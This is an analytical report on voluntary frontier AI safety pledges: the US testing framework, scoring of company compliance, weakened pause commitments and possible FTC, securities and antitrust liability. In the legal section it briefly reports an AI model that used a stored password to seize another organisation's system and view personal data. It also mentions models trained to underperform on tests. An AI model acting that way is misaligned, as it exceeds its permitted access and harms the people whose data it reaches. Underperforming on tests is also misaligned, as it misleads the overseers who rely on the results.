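The partners are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might get help from covered models. A hospital that could find its own software flaws before attackers got the same model would benefit even if the government found nothing in its own tests.

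The order's disclaimer of licensing power applies only to "this section" and does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had already identified export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act as promising ways to oversee AI without new legislation. They thought a robust system would almost certainly need a new law, but the government made one company withdraw a product without one.

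| | Bletchley, 2023 | US testing agreements, 2024 to 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Nine | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | No official list |
| Main risks | National security, safety and harm to society | National security, with broader safety research in 2024 | Hacking |
| When testing happens | Before and after release | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
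| Who sees results | Governments, where sharing is safe | The company and government agencies | Government agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |
| Power to delay a release | None | None announced | None |

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said officials finished the voluntary framework on time, and it met with industry on 4 August to go over it. It does not plan to publish the document, and only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

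Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting. The AI Now Institute lists the same five large companies and Google as participants. Attending is a weaker commitment than agreeing to hand over models. OpenAI and Google have each said they gave the government early access to a model before the framework was finished.

The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House had also not said whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Britain would be an obvious candidate, given its institute's experience.

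Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy may also help large companies at the expense of small ones, because a start-up that doesn't know the rules can't plan a launch around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers did not get to preview it. At least one supporter of open models, Nvidia, did attend the August meeting.

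### Can a company refuse?

A company can legally refuse to let a government test its model. The argument that it can't refuse in practice relies mostly on what happened to Anthropic. On 12 June the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which users were American.

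On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Its letter noted that the company had committed to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls soon afterwards. That commitment is hard to call freely given, because Anthropic made it while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market.

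It is less clear whether OpenAI's limits were voluntary. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI first gave the model to 20 partners on the day of the Commerce letter. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI described this as a limited preview at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company considered its situation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

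The libertarian Cato Institute calls the US government's voluntary testing "a licensing system in disguise" and expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse tests. It considers this worse than formal licensing in one respect, because a company has no clear decision to dispute. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion about licensing, as did Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises Ball's complaint that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared.

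Anthropic had had a testing agreement since 2024, and the agreement did not prevent the export controls. That is a problem for treating its case as a warning to companies that refuse tests. In the earlier model of signing under threat, a company cooperates only if doing so lowers the chance of something worse. Suppose export controls would cost a developer 500, and the chance of facing them is 20% if it refuses tests and 8% if it accepts. Accepting lowers the expected cost of the controls from 100 to 40, so the developer should accept a review that costs up to 60. If the chance is 20% either way, it has no reason to accept a review that costs anything.

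Companies don't know these probabilities, and they probably assume that cooperation helps. The dispute over the May draft also suggests this, because the choice between a 30-day and a 90-day review would hardly have mattered if companies could ignore the review without consequences.

Developers have reasons besides fear to take part. Just Security argues that companies often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and that this order could give both industry and the White House more power. A developer gets free testing by people with access to classified information, and some say in which customers get access first. In return, it may face probing questions about its training data and design, and it has to trust the government to protect valuable secrets on federal computers.

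The scheme is voluntary in law, but a large American developer would take a serious risk by refusing. A foreign developer would risk less. So would one that has already published its weights, because American export rules generally don't cover published software.

### Can a secret test reassure the public?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026) makes this objection most fully in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, arguing that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If people don't know the criteria or the results, they have to trust the White House as well as the company. They also can't rule out that a model passed or failed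 because of its developer's connections in government, or lack of them.

Some secrecy is justified. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do well on them, or to do badly to avoid being covered. Detailed results could also show criminals which model to use. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold information that would help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The order supports this distinction, since it classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret.

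Londoño goes too far in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. Testing can make a model safer even if the public never hears about it, as may have happened with the changes to GPT-5.6. But testing the public never hears about can't do much for public confidence, and testing only for hacking skill can't answer Londoño's question about whether models are misaligned.

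The British report on Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a government can inform the public without helping attackers. It gave the model's success rate and the main limits of the test, but left out details useful for a real attack. The White House could publish the same information for each covered model, along with the names of the companies taking part, and keep its test questions secret.

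## Did the companies keep their promises?

Companies kept some of their promises, but outsiders can't tell whether they kept many of the others. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that the sixteen White House signatories had done just over half of what they promised. Of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, twelve did so, and at least five of those have since weakened theirs. It is even harder to tell whether signing changed any company's behavior.

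### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. For example, they split the red-teaming commitment into three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all five dangers listed in the text.

The researchers judged each company by what it had published itself by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed, and ignored leaks and press reports. For each indicator, a company got one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

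Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this rate is decent but not impressive. The whole team then discussed the other 117 until they agreed. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are often too vague to show what would count as keeping them.

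The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September.

| Commitment | Average score | What to bear in mind |
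|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Half the companies made no images or audio and got full marks anyway |
| Public reports | 64% | The only commitment that required companies to publish anything |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Very broad indicators, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen got a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium |
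| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all five dangers |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both figures |

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise. The company may still have kept it. For example, it could have an excellent programme for catching employees who steal model weights and good reason to keep the details private. A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign of failure for the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, because the reward can't attract reports if nobody knows about it.

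A missing public report is the best evidence of a breach, because the promise was simply to publish one. Only five of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting their safety evaluations. But the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough for the commitments to cover it, so a company with a weak flagship may have had no duty to report.

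The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The largest distortion comes from watermarking, where eight companies each got all four points although they made no models that produce images or audio. Without those 32 points, the total falls from 256 out of 480 (53%) to 224 out of 448 (50%).

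The two figures for model weights differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. Its table gives Palantir all three points, which makes the average 22.9%. Its text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which makes the average 16.7%, rounded to 17% in the abstract. Scoring Palantir zero on model weights would lower the overall average only from 53.3% to 52.7%. At least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing about protecting model weights that earned a point. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got two points each.

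Companies' own accounts of their progress are not a good substitute for this kind of scoring. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its word, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as information sharing, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it had shared information it had not made public. They were more impressed by a web page where Anthropic lists each commitment next to what it has done about it. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic has done enough, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

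### Who published a safety framework?

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had done so. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again in its December edition.

Eight of the twenty signatories had not published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so some researchers count them as having partly complied. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having failed to comply.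 It notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but adds that the problem was not specific to China.

Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may have written one for the EU's AI Office, because the code of practice it signed requires one for models with systemic risk. But a confidential document would not fulfill the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish a framework.

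A company could also publish a framework without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly after the deadline. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B- for Anthropic. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, both of which are on METR's list of companies with frameworks.

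METR's December 2025 comparison of the twenty signatories shows whose frameworks lacked one or more of three elements of the Seoul promise: capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and conditions for halting development.

| Framework in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published, with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Published, with at least one missing | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
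| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| None published | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

By this measure, only six of the twenty companies had written down the core of their promises. Cohere's framework had none of the three elements. But the six include most of the leading American developers, whose models were the most likely to become dangerous first.

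### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

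A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% on one it only acknowledges, and 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% as the detail increases. Firm language ("we will") scores higher than vague language ("we may consider"). One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties the framework describes. Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a Chief Responsible AI Officer without defining the job, and eight companies got 0%. One researcher first scored three of the four subjects and another scored the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

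Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing approach to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what others already do.

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and the companies never agreed to meet the standards of the nuclear industry, so Anthropic's score does not mean that it kept a third of its Seoul promises. Some of the individual results do bear on Seoul, however. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which makes it very hard to show that a company has exceeded its own limit. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because the frameworks mostly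 described research that the companies hoped to do.

The study also grades documents rather than conduct. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A company that sets its thresholds far too high can still score well for having them, and a careful company can score poorly if it writes a thin document. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

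### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet, but published no report on its safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not published one because the release was "experimental". By then Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

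Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results from specific tests, which showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though Google did not yet consider them dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of its Seoul promise to assess risks before release, because the first report came weeks late and did not mention outside testing. The group also argues that Google explicitly broke its Seoul promise to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in its assessments, because the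 company would not answer when reporters asked.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the model had gone through "rigorous safety checks" by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. It told TIME that three outside organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had also received the model. But it said it had given the model to the UK institute only after the release.

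The wording of the commitments gives the first charge little support. The companies promised to assess a model before releasing it, and nobody has shown that Google didn't. They agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the text set no date for publishing the results. The second charge is stronger, because Google took five months to explain who had tested the model, and did so in reply to a journalist. Google could still argue that it eventually kept that promise, which had no deadline either.

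Google's 2023 promise to the White House also set no deadline for public reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to be covered, so Google owed the public a report on it. A report published a month after a model's release can still help researchers, but it comes too late for anyone deciding on the first day whether to trust the model, or for anyone who would have objected to the release.

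Google's least convincing argument is that the release was experimental. If a company can call a release to all its free users an experiment, it can postpone its report for as long as it likes, though it may reasonably try out a model on a few hundred volunteers before finishing the report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a fixed timetable and to name its outside testers. There would have been little to dispute if the original promises had included those three details.

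Other companies had similar disputes that year. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that writes long research summaries, 22 days after releasing it. It published no report on GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's newer reasoning models did better on many tests. The more natural reading of the White House text is that the 2023 threshold stayed at GPT-4's level, and on that reading OpenAI's argument fails.

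### Weaker frameworks

Several companies have since revised their frameworks to promise less, and not all of them gave the public reasons that the Seoul text requires.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. Stelling and colleagues compared them and found that a commitment to have outside red teams test the company's safeguards had disappeared. The final version says only that xAI "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, which became another "may". xAI removed some specific capability thresholds as well, a month after releasing Grok 4, which had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

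Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed. The third version of its framework added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, which the Future of Life Institute counts as progress. But the new version also made some thresholds vaguer. The second version set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The third compares the pace only with "historical rates". Under the third version, the company can also consider how much a model adds to the existing risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

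Anthropic made the most discussed change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Whether it would consider a pause now depended partly on what its competitors were doing. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation, so it followed the procedure agreed in Seoul. The change itself is harder to reconcile with that agreement, because the companies had promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous, with no exception for competition.

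The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns may have influenced their view of how much damage the changes did, but Stelling and colleagues' work also shows the changes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

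Companies have a serious argument for making their promises conditional. If a cautious developer stops and a reckless one continues, the dangerous model still gets built, and the cautious developer loses its influence over what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards.

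If four developers each promise to keep a safeguard only as long as the other three do, and one drops it, the others can drop it too without breaking their word. The promise is therefore only as reliable as the least careful company. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would slow or pause only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

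### A model held back

A few weeks after weakening its pause commitment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

The Seoul commitments called for this kind of restraint. Anthropic found a dangerous ability, judged an ordinary release too risky, and restricted the release instead, giving up some sales. It kept developing its models, though, and in June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards.

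It is also unclear how much the promise influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. The company would have had good reasons to be careful even without it. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably a much harsher response from the government. It restricted the model soon after loosening its own rules, which suggests that such reasons can matter more than the exact wording of a commitment. A sceptic could add that Anthropic gave up less than it seems, because giving a powerful tool to a few large customers is also good marketing.

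### Would they have done it anyway?

To measure what a pledge achieved, a researcher has to estimate what the same companies would have done without it. Wang and colleagues could not do this because they scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once, after signing.

Suppose that signatories' scores had risen from 40% to 55% over two years, while those of similar companies that never signed had risen from 20% to 30%. Then 10 points of the signatories' 15-point gain probably came from something other than the pledge, such as customers asking more questions about safety. The pledge would account for the remaining 5 points. Even this estimate could be too high, because companies that were already planning to improve may be more willing to sign.

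The July signatories probably scored higher than the September signatories because of the kind of companies they were, rather than because they signed first. The two groups signed only seven weeks apart, and both had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, did not belong and scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI from the September group. A large developer of frontier models already has red teams and publishes technical reports, whereas a company that mostly builds on other firms' models has less to test.

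The companies also often scored best on commitments they had a commercial reason to keep. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which is useful advertising. They scored much worse on protecting model weights, which is expensive and invisible to customers. This fits the economic model described earlier, in which companies neglect promises that nobody can check. But companies that protected their weights carefully and kept the details secret would get the same scores.

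The Seoul frameworks are better evidence that a pledge can change what companies do. Three companies had already published frameworks before the summit, so the pledge can't explain those, but the timing of the rest suggests it had an effect. The number of frameworks rose from four in September 2024 to twelve in March 2025, then stopped rising. More than half of the twelve appeared in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so at least seven came out in the first three months of the year, around the deadline. If customers or general concern about AI had been the main cause, the frameworks would probably have appeared more gradually, and some of the companies without one would have followed later in the year. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed in Seoul, had not published one either.

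The EU's code of practice, which was still in draft at the time, also calls for a framework and may have encouraged some companies to start one. But it doesn't explain why so many finished in time for Paris, because the EU's duties did not apply until August.

The Seoul promise probably led several companies to write and publish a document that they would otherwise have written later or not at all. Nobody has good data on whether those documents made any model safer. Finding out would take records from inside the companies of which tests they added after signing, which releases they delayed, and what they would have done under their old rules. As a modest first step, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have changed because of it.

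## Can breaking a voluntary promise have legal consequences?

Breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences in the United States, mainly under consumer protection law. A company that tells customers it is keeping a pledge when it isn't may be deceiving them, which is illegal. By early December 2026, no court or agency had announced a penalty against a company for breaking a frontier safety pledge.

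### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in 2023 that the White House signatories could face action under Section 5 if they broke their promises, because the promises were public. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner report in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* that an unnamed FTC official told the Washington Post much the same.

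In a policy statement that it sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) listed three things it must show:

- a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances
- the matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

One of the more precise promises of 2023 was to publish a report on each significant new model. Suppose a developer tells customers on its website that it follows the White House commitments, then releases a powerful chatbot and never publishes a report. The statement is false, and a reasonable customer could easily believe it. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived, and it presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

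The company would still have defences. It could produce a survey showing that its customers don't care about safety reports. It could argue that the promise didn't cover the model, much as OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It could also argue that the report was only late, since the promise set no deadline.

The FTC would have a weaker case if the company had signed in 2023 and never mentioned the promise again. A promise isn't false when a company makes it if the company means to keep it, and few people choose a chatbot because of a White House document. The FTC does treat a misleading headline as deceptive even when the small print is accurate, and the fact sheet overstated the watermarking commitment in the full text. But the White House issued the fact sheet, so the FTC would need to find a company that had repeated the claim.

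Progress reports give the FTC more to check. Anthropic (2025) described how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Each factual statement in such a report is true or false when the company publishes it, although "working towards" leaves room for promises the company hasn't kept yet.

The promise to prioritise research on AI's risks to society would be much harder to enforce. If a company with thousands of engineers assigns three of them to this research, the FTC would have to prove that a reasonable consumer expected more, and the promise sets no minimum. The FTC also generally ignores obvious exaggeration and honest opinions.

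The red-teaming commitment falls somewhere in between. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) pointed out that it specifies no common set of tests. A company that ran no tests would be lying if it said it had, but one that ran a few poor tests might not be.

The FTC can treat even an opinion as deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it. For example, a chief executive might call a model safe while internal emails show that the company believes otherwise. Outsiders rarely see such emails, so a case like this would probably depend on the FTC's power to demand documents.

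### Broken privacy promises

The law firm Kelley Drye predicted that the FTC would find ways to enforce the 2023 commitments. The firm's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* notes that the agency has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, though most settled. Judges have therefore had few chances to decide how far the FTC can take this approach.

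The closest precedent is probably the FTC's 2011 case against Google. Google had told Gmail users that it would ask for their consent before using their information for a new purpose, and then used it to launch a social network called Buzz. It had also certified that it followed Safe Harbor, a voluntary set of privacy principles that the US Commerce Department had agreed with the EU. The FTC alleged that both statements were deceptive. So a company can face legal action over a voluntary scheme arranged by a government, at least if it has formally certified that it complies, which the White House commitments do not require.

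In 2011 Google agreed to set up a privacy programme and have outsiders audit it for 20 years, but it paid no fine. The following year it paid $22.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had broken that agreement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. An AI developer that broke a pledge would therefore be more likely to face years of supervision than an immediate fine.

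### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the White House accord.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence, much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs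 testify in expanding AI safety probe*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

It is not publicly known whether the companies' safety pledges are part of the investigation. The FTC has confirmed that it is looking for possible consumer protection violations but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's reports don't mention the pledges. The demand for marketing materials could cover statements about safety, and perhaps the pledges, but that is a guess.

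The FTC may not need a broken promise, because it can also act against "unfair" conduct, which causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes an incident in which an early Anthropic model used a stored password to take control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. An unfairness case about that incident would not depend on anything Anthropic had promised, but the FTC would still have to show substantial injury, which could be difficult if the model viewed only one person's data.

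Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with AI companies over safety incidents. Anthropic has told investors that its safety views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Curi thought the FTC's focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm this warning, although OpenAI received a similar demand for documents. Selective enforcement would be a particular problem for pledges, because a company that has made many detailed promises gives a hostile agency more to investigate than one that has made none.

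### Investors, contracts, negligence and the states

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document a company files to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to list on the stock market, describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. But courts often find general statements of good intentions too vague to support a claim. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors who had relied on a health insurer's statements about its commitment to following the rules.

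Specific disclosures carry more legal weight, but they can also protect a company. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and that similar pauses could reduce its revenue. Shareholders would find it hard to argue later that they had not been warned.

Anthropic's S-1 filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning makes it harder for investors to say that Anthropic hid the danger, but people harmed by a model could cite it as proof that the company knew about the risk.

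Such people would probably sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Almazora reports that Anthropic lists negligence and failure to warn among the claims it could face, and considers it unsettled whether the law should treat AI as a product or a service. A pledge could be useful evidence in such a case. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers could argue that testing for hacking was a reasonable precaution because sixteen companies had promised to do it. A developer that had done the tests could use the same pledge in its defence. Neither argument would be decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them. A court could similarly decide that reasonable care required more than the AI industry had promised.

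A pledge can become enforceable if an agency writes it into a government contract, as Tillipman expects some to do with the testing framework. A contractor that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid can then owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies. A promise that appears only on a White House web page would not normally create this liability, because the promise has to matter to the government's decision to pay.

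State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws, and many can seek penalties for a first offence. Curi reported that a group of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That claim is legally similar to one about a broken safety pledge, since both depend on what a company told the public. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a company that misled 40,000 subscribers could face up to $100 million if a court counted each subscriber as one violation.

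### When rivals agree on standards

Companies can also face legal consequences for making a promise together, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Most of the 2023 signatories compete with one another, and they agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

Most safety cooperation carries little legal risk. If OpenAI and Google share a method for testing whether a model can help make a toxin, customers lose nothing and both companies can still release whatever they like. An agreement that neither will release a model above a certain capability carries more legal risk, because it limits what customers can buy. The joint pause that several developers have said they could support would raise the same problem.

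Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they said that competition makes them careless, though they might have more success defending a narrow agreement on a specific hazard.

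A request from the White House does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape antitrust law just because officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme. But Congress can grant an exemption. In 2020 the federal government used a Defense Production Act procedure that gives companies an antitrust defence to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. The White House did not use this procedure for the 2023 AI commitments.

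### Does legal risk make promises vaguer?

If precise promises are the easiest to enforce, companies have a reason to avoid making them. Suppose a promise to publish a safety report on the day of release earns a company goodwill worth 10, but the company has a 5% chance of accidentally missing the deadline, which would cost it 300 in legal trouble. The expected legal cost is 15, so the promise isn't worth making. A promise to publish "in a timely manner" earns goodwill worth only 6, but if the chance of legal trouble is 1%, the expected cost is 3. The company will choose the vaguer promise. If legal trouble cost 50 instead, it would choose the precise one.

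Furchtgott-Roth and Arner raise a related objection about fairness. They suspect the White House pressured companies into signing and find it astonishing that the government might then treat departures from a "voluntary" agreement as illegal. But they offer no evidence of threats, and the law on deceptive statements was decades old when the companies signed. The companies' lawyers would have known about it.

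Little evidence so far suggests that fear of lawsuits has changed how companies word their pledges. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was mainly concerned about competitors. It replaced the promise with goals that it publishes and grades itself against, according to the essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Whatever the reason, goals are harder to sue over than promises. State laws that make published frameworks enforceable may give companies more reason to word them cautiously.

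Vague wording also protects companies less than they might expect. Kelley Drye notes that the FTC has won settlements over notoriously opaque privacy policies. Under the 1983 statement, if reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. To avoid this liability, a company would have to say almost nothing about safety, which could put off business customers.

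Others see value in the legal risk. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argues that party politics so often blocks legislation that the pledges may be the strongest available way to hold American companies accountable, partly because they support the FTC's authority. Kelley Drye agrees that the FTC can enforce the pledges but doesn't consider them a substitute for legislation.

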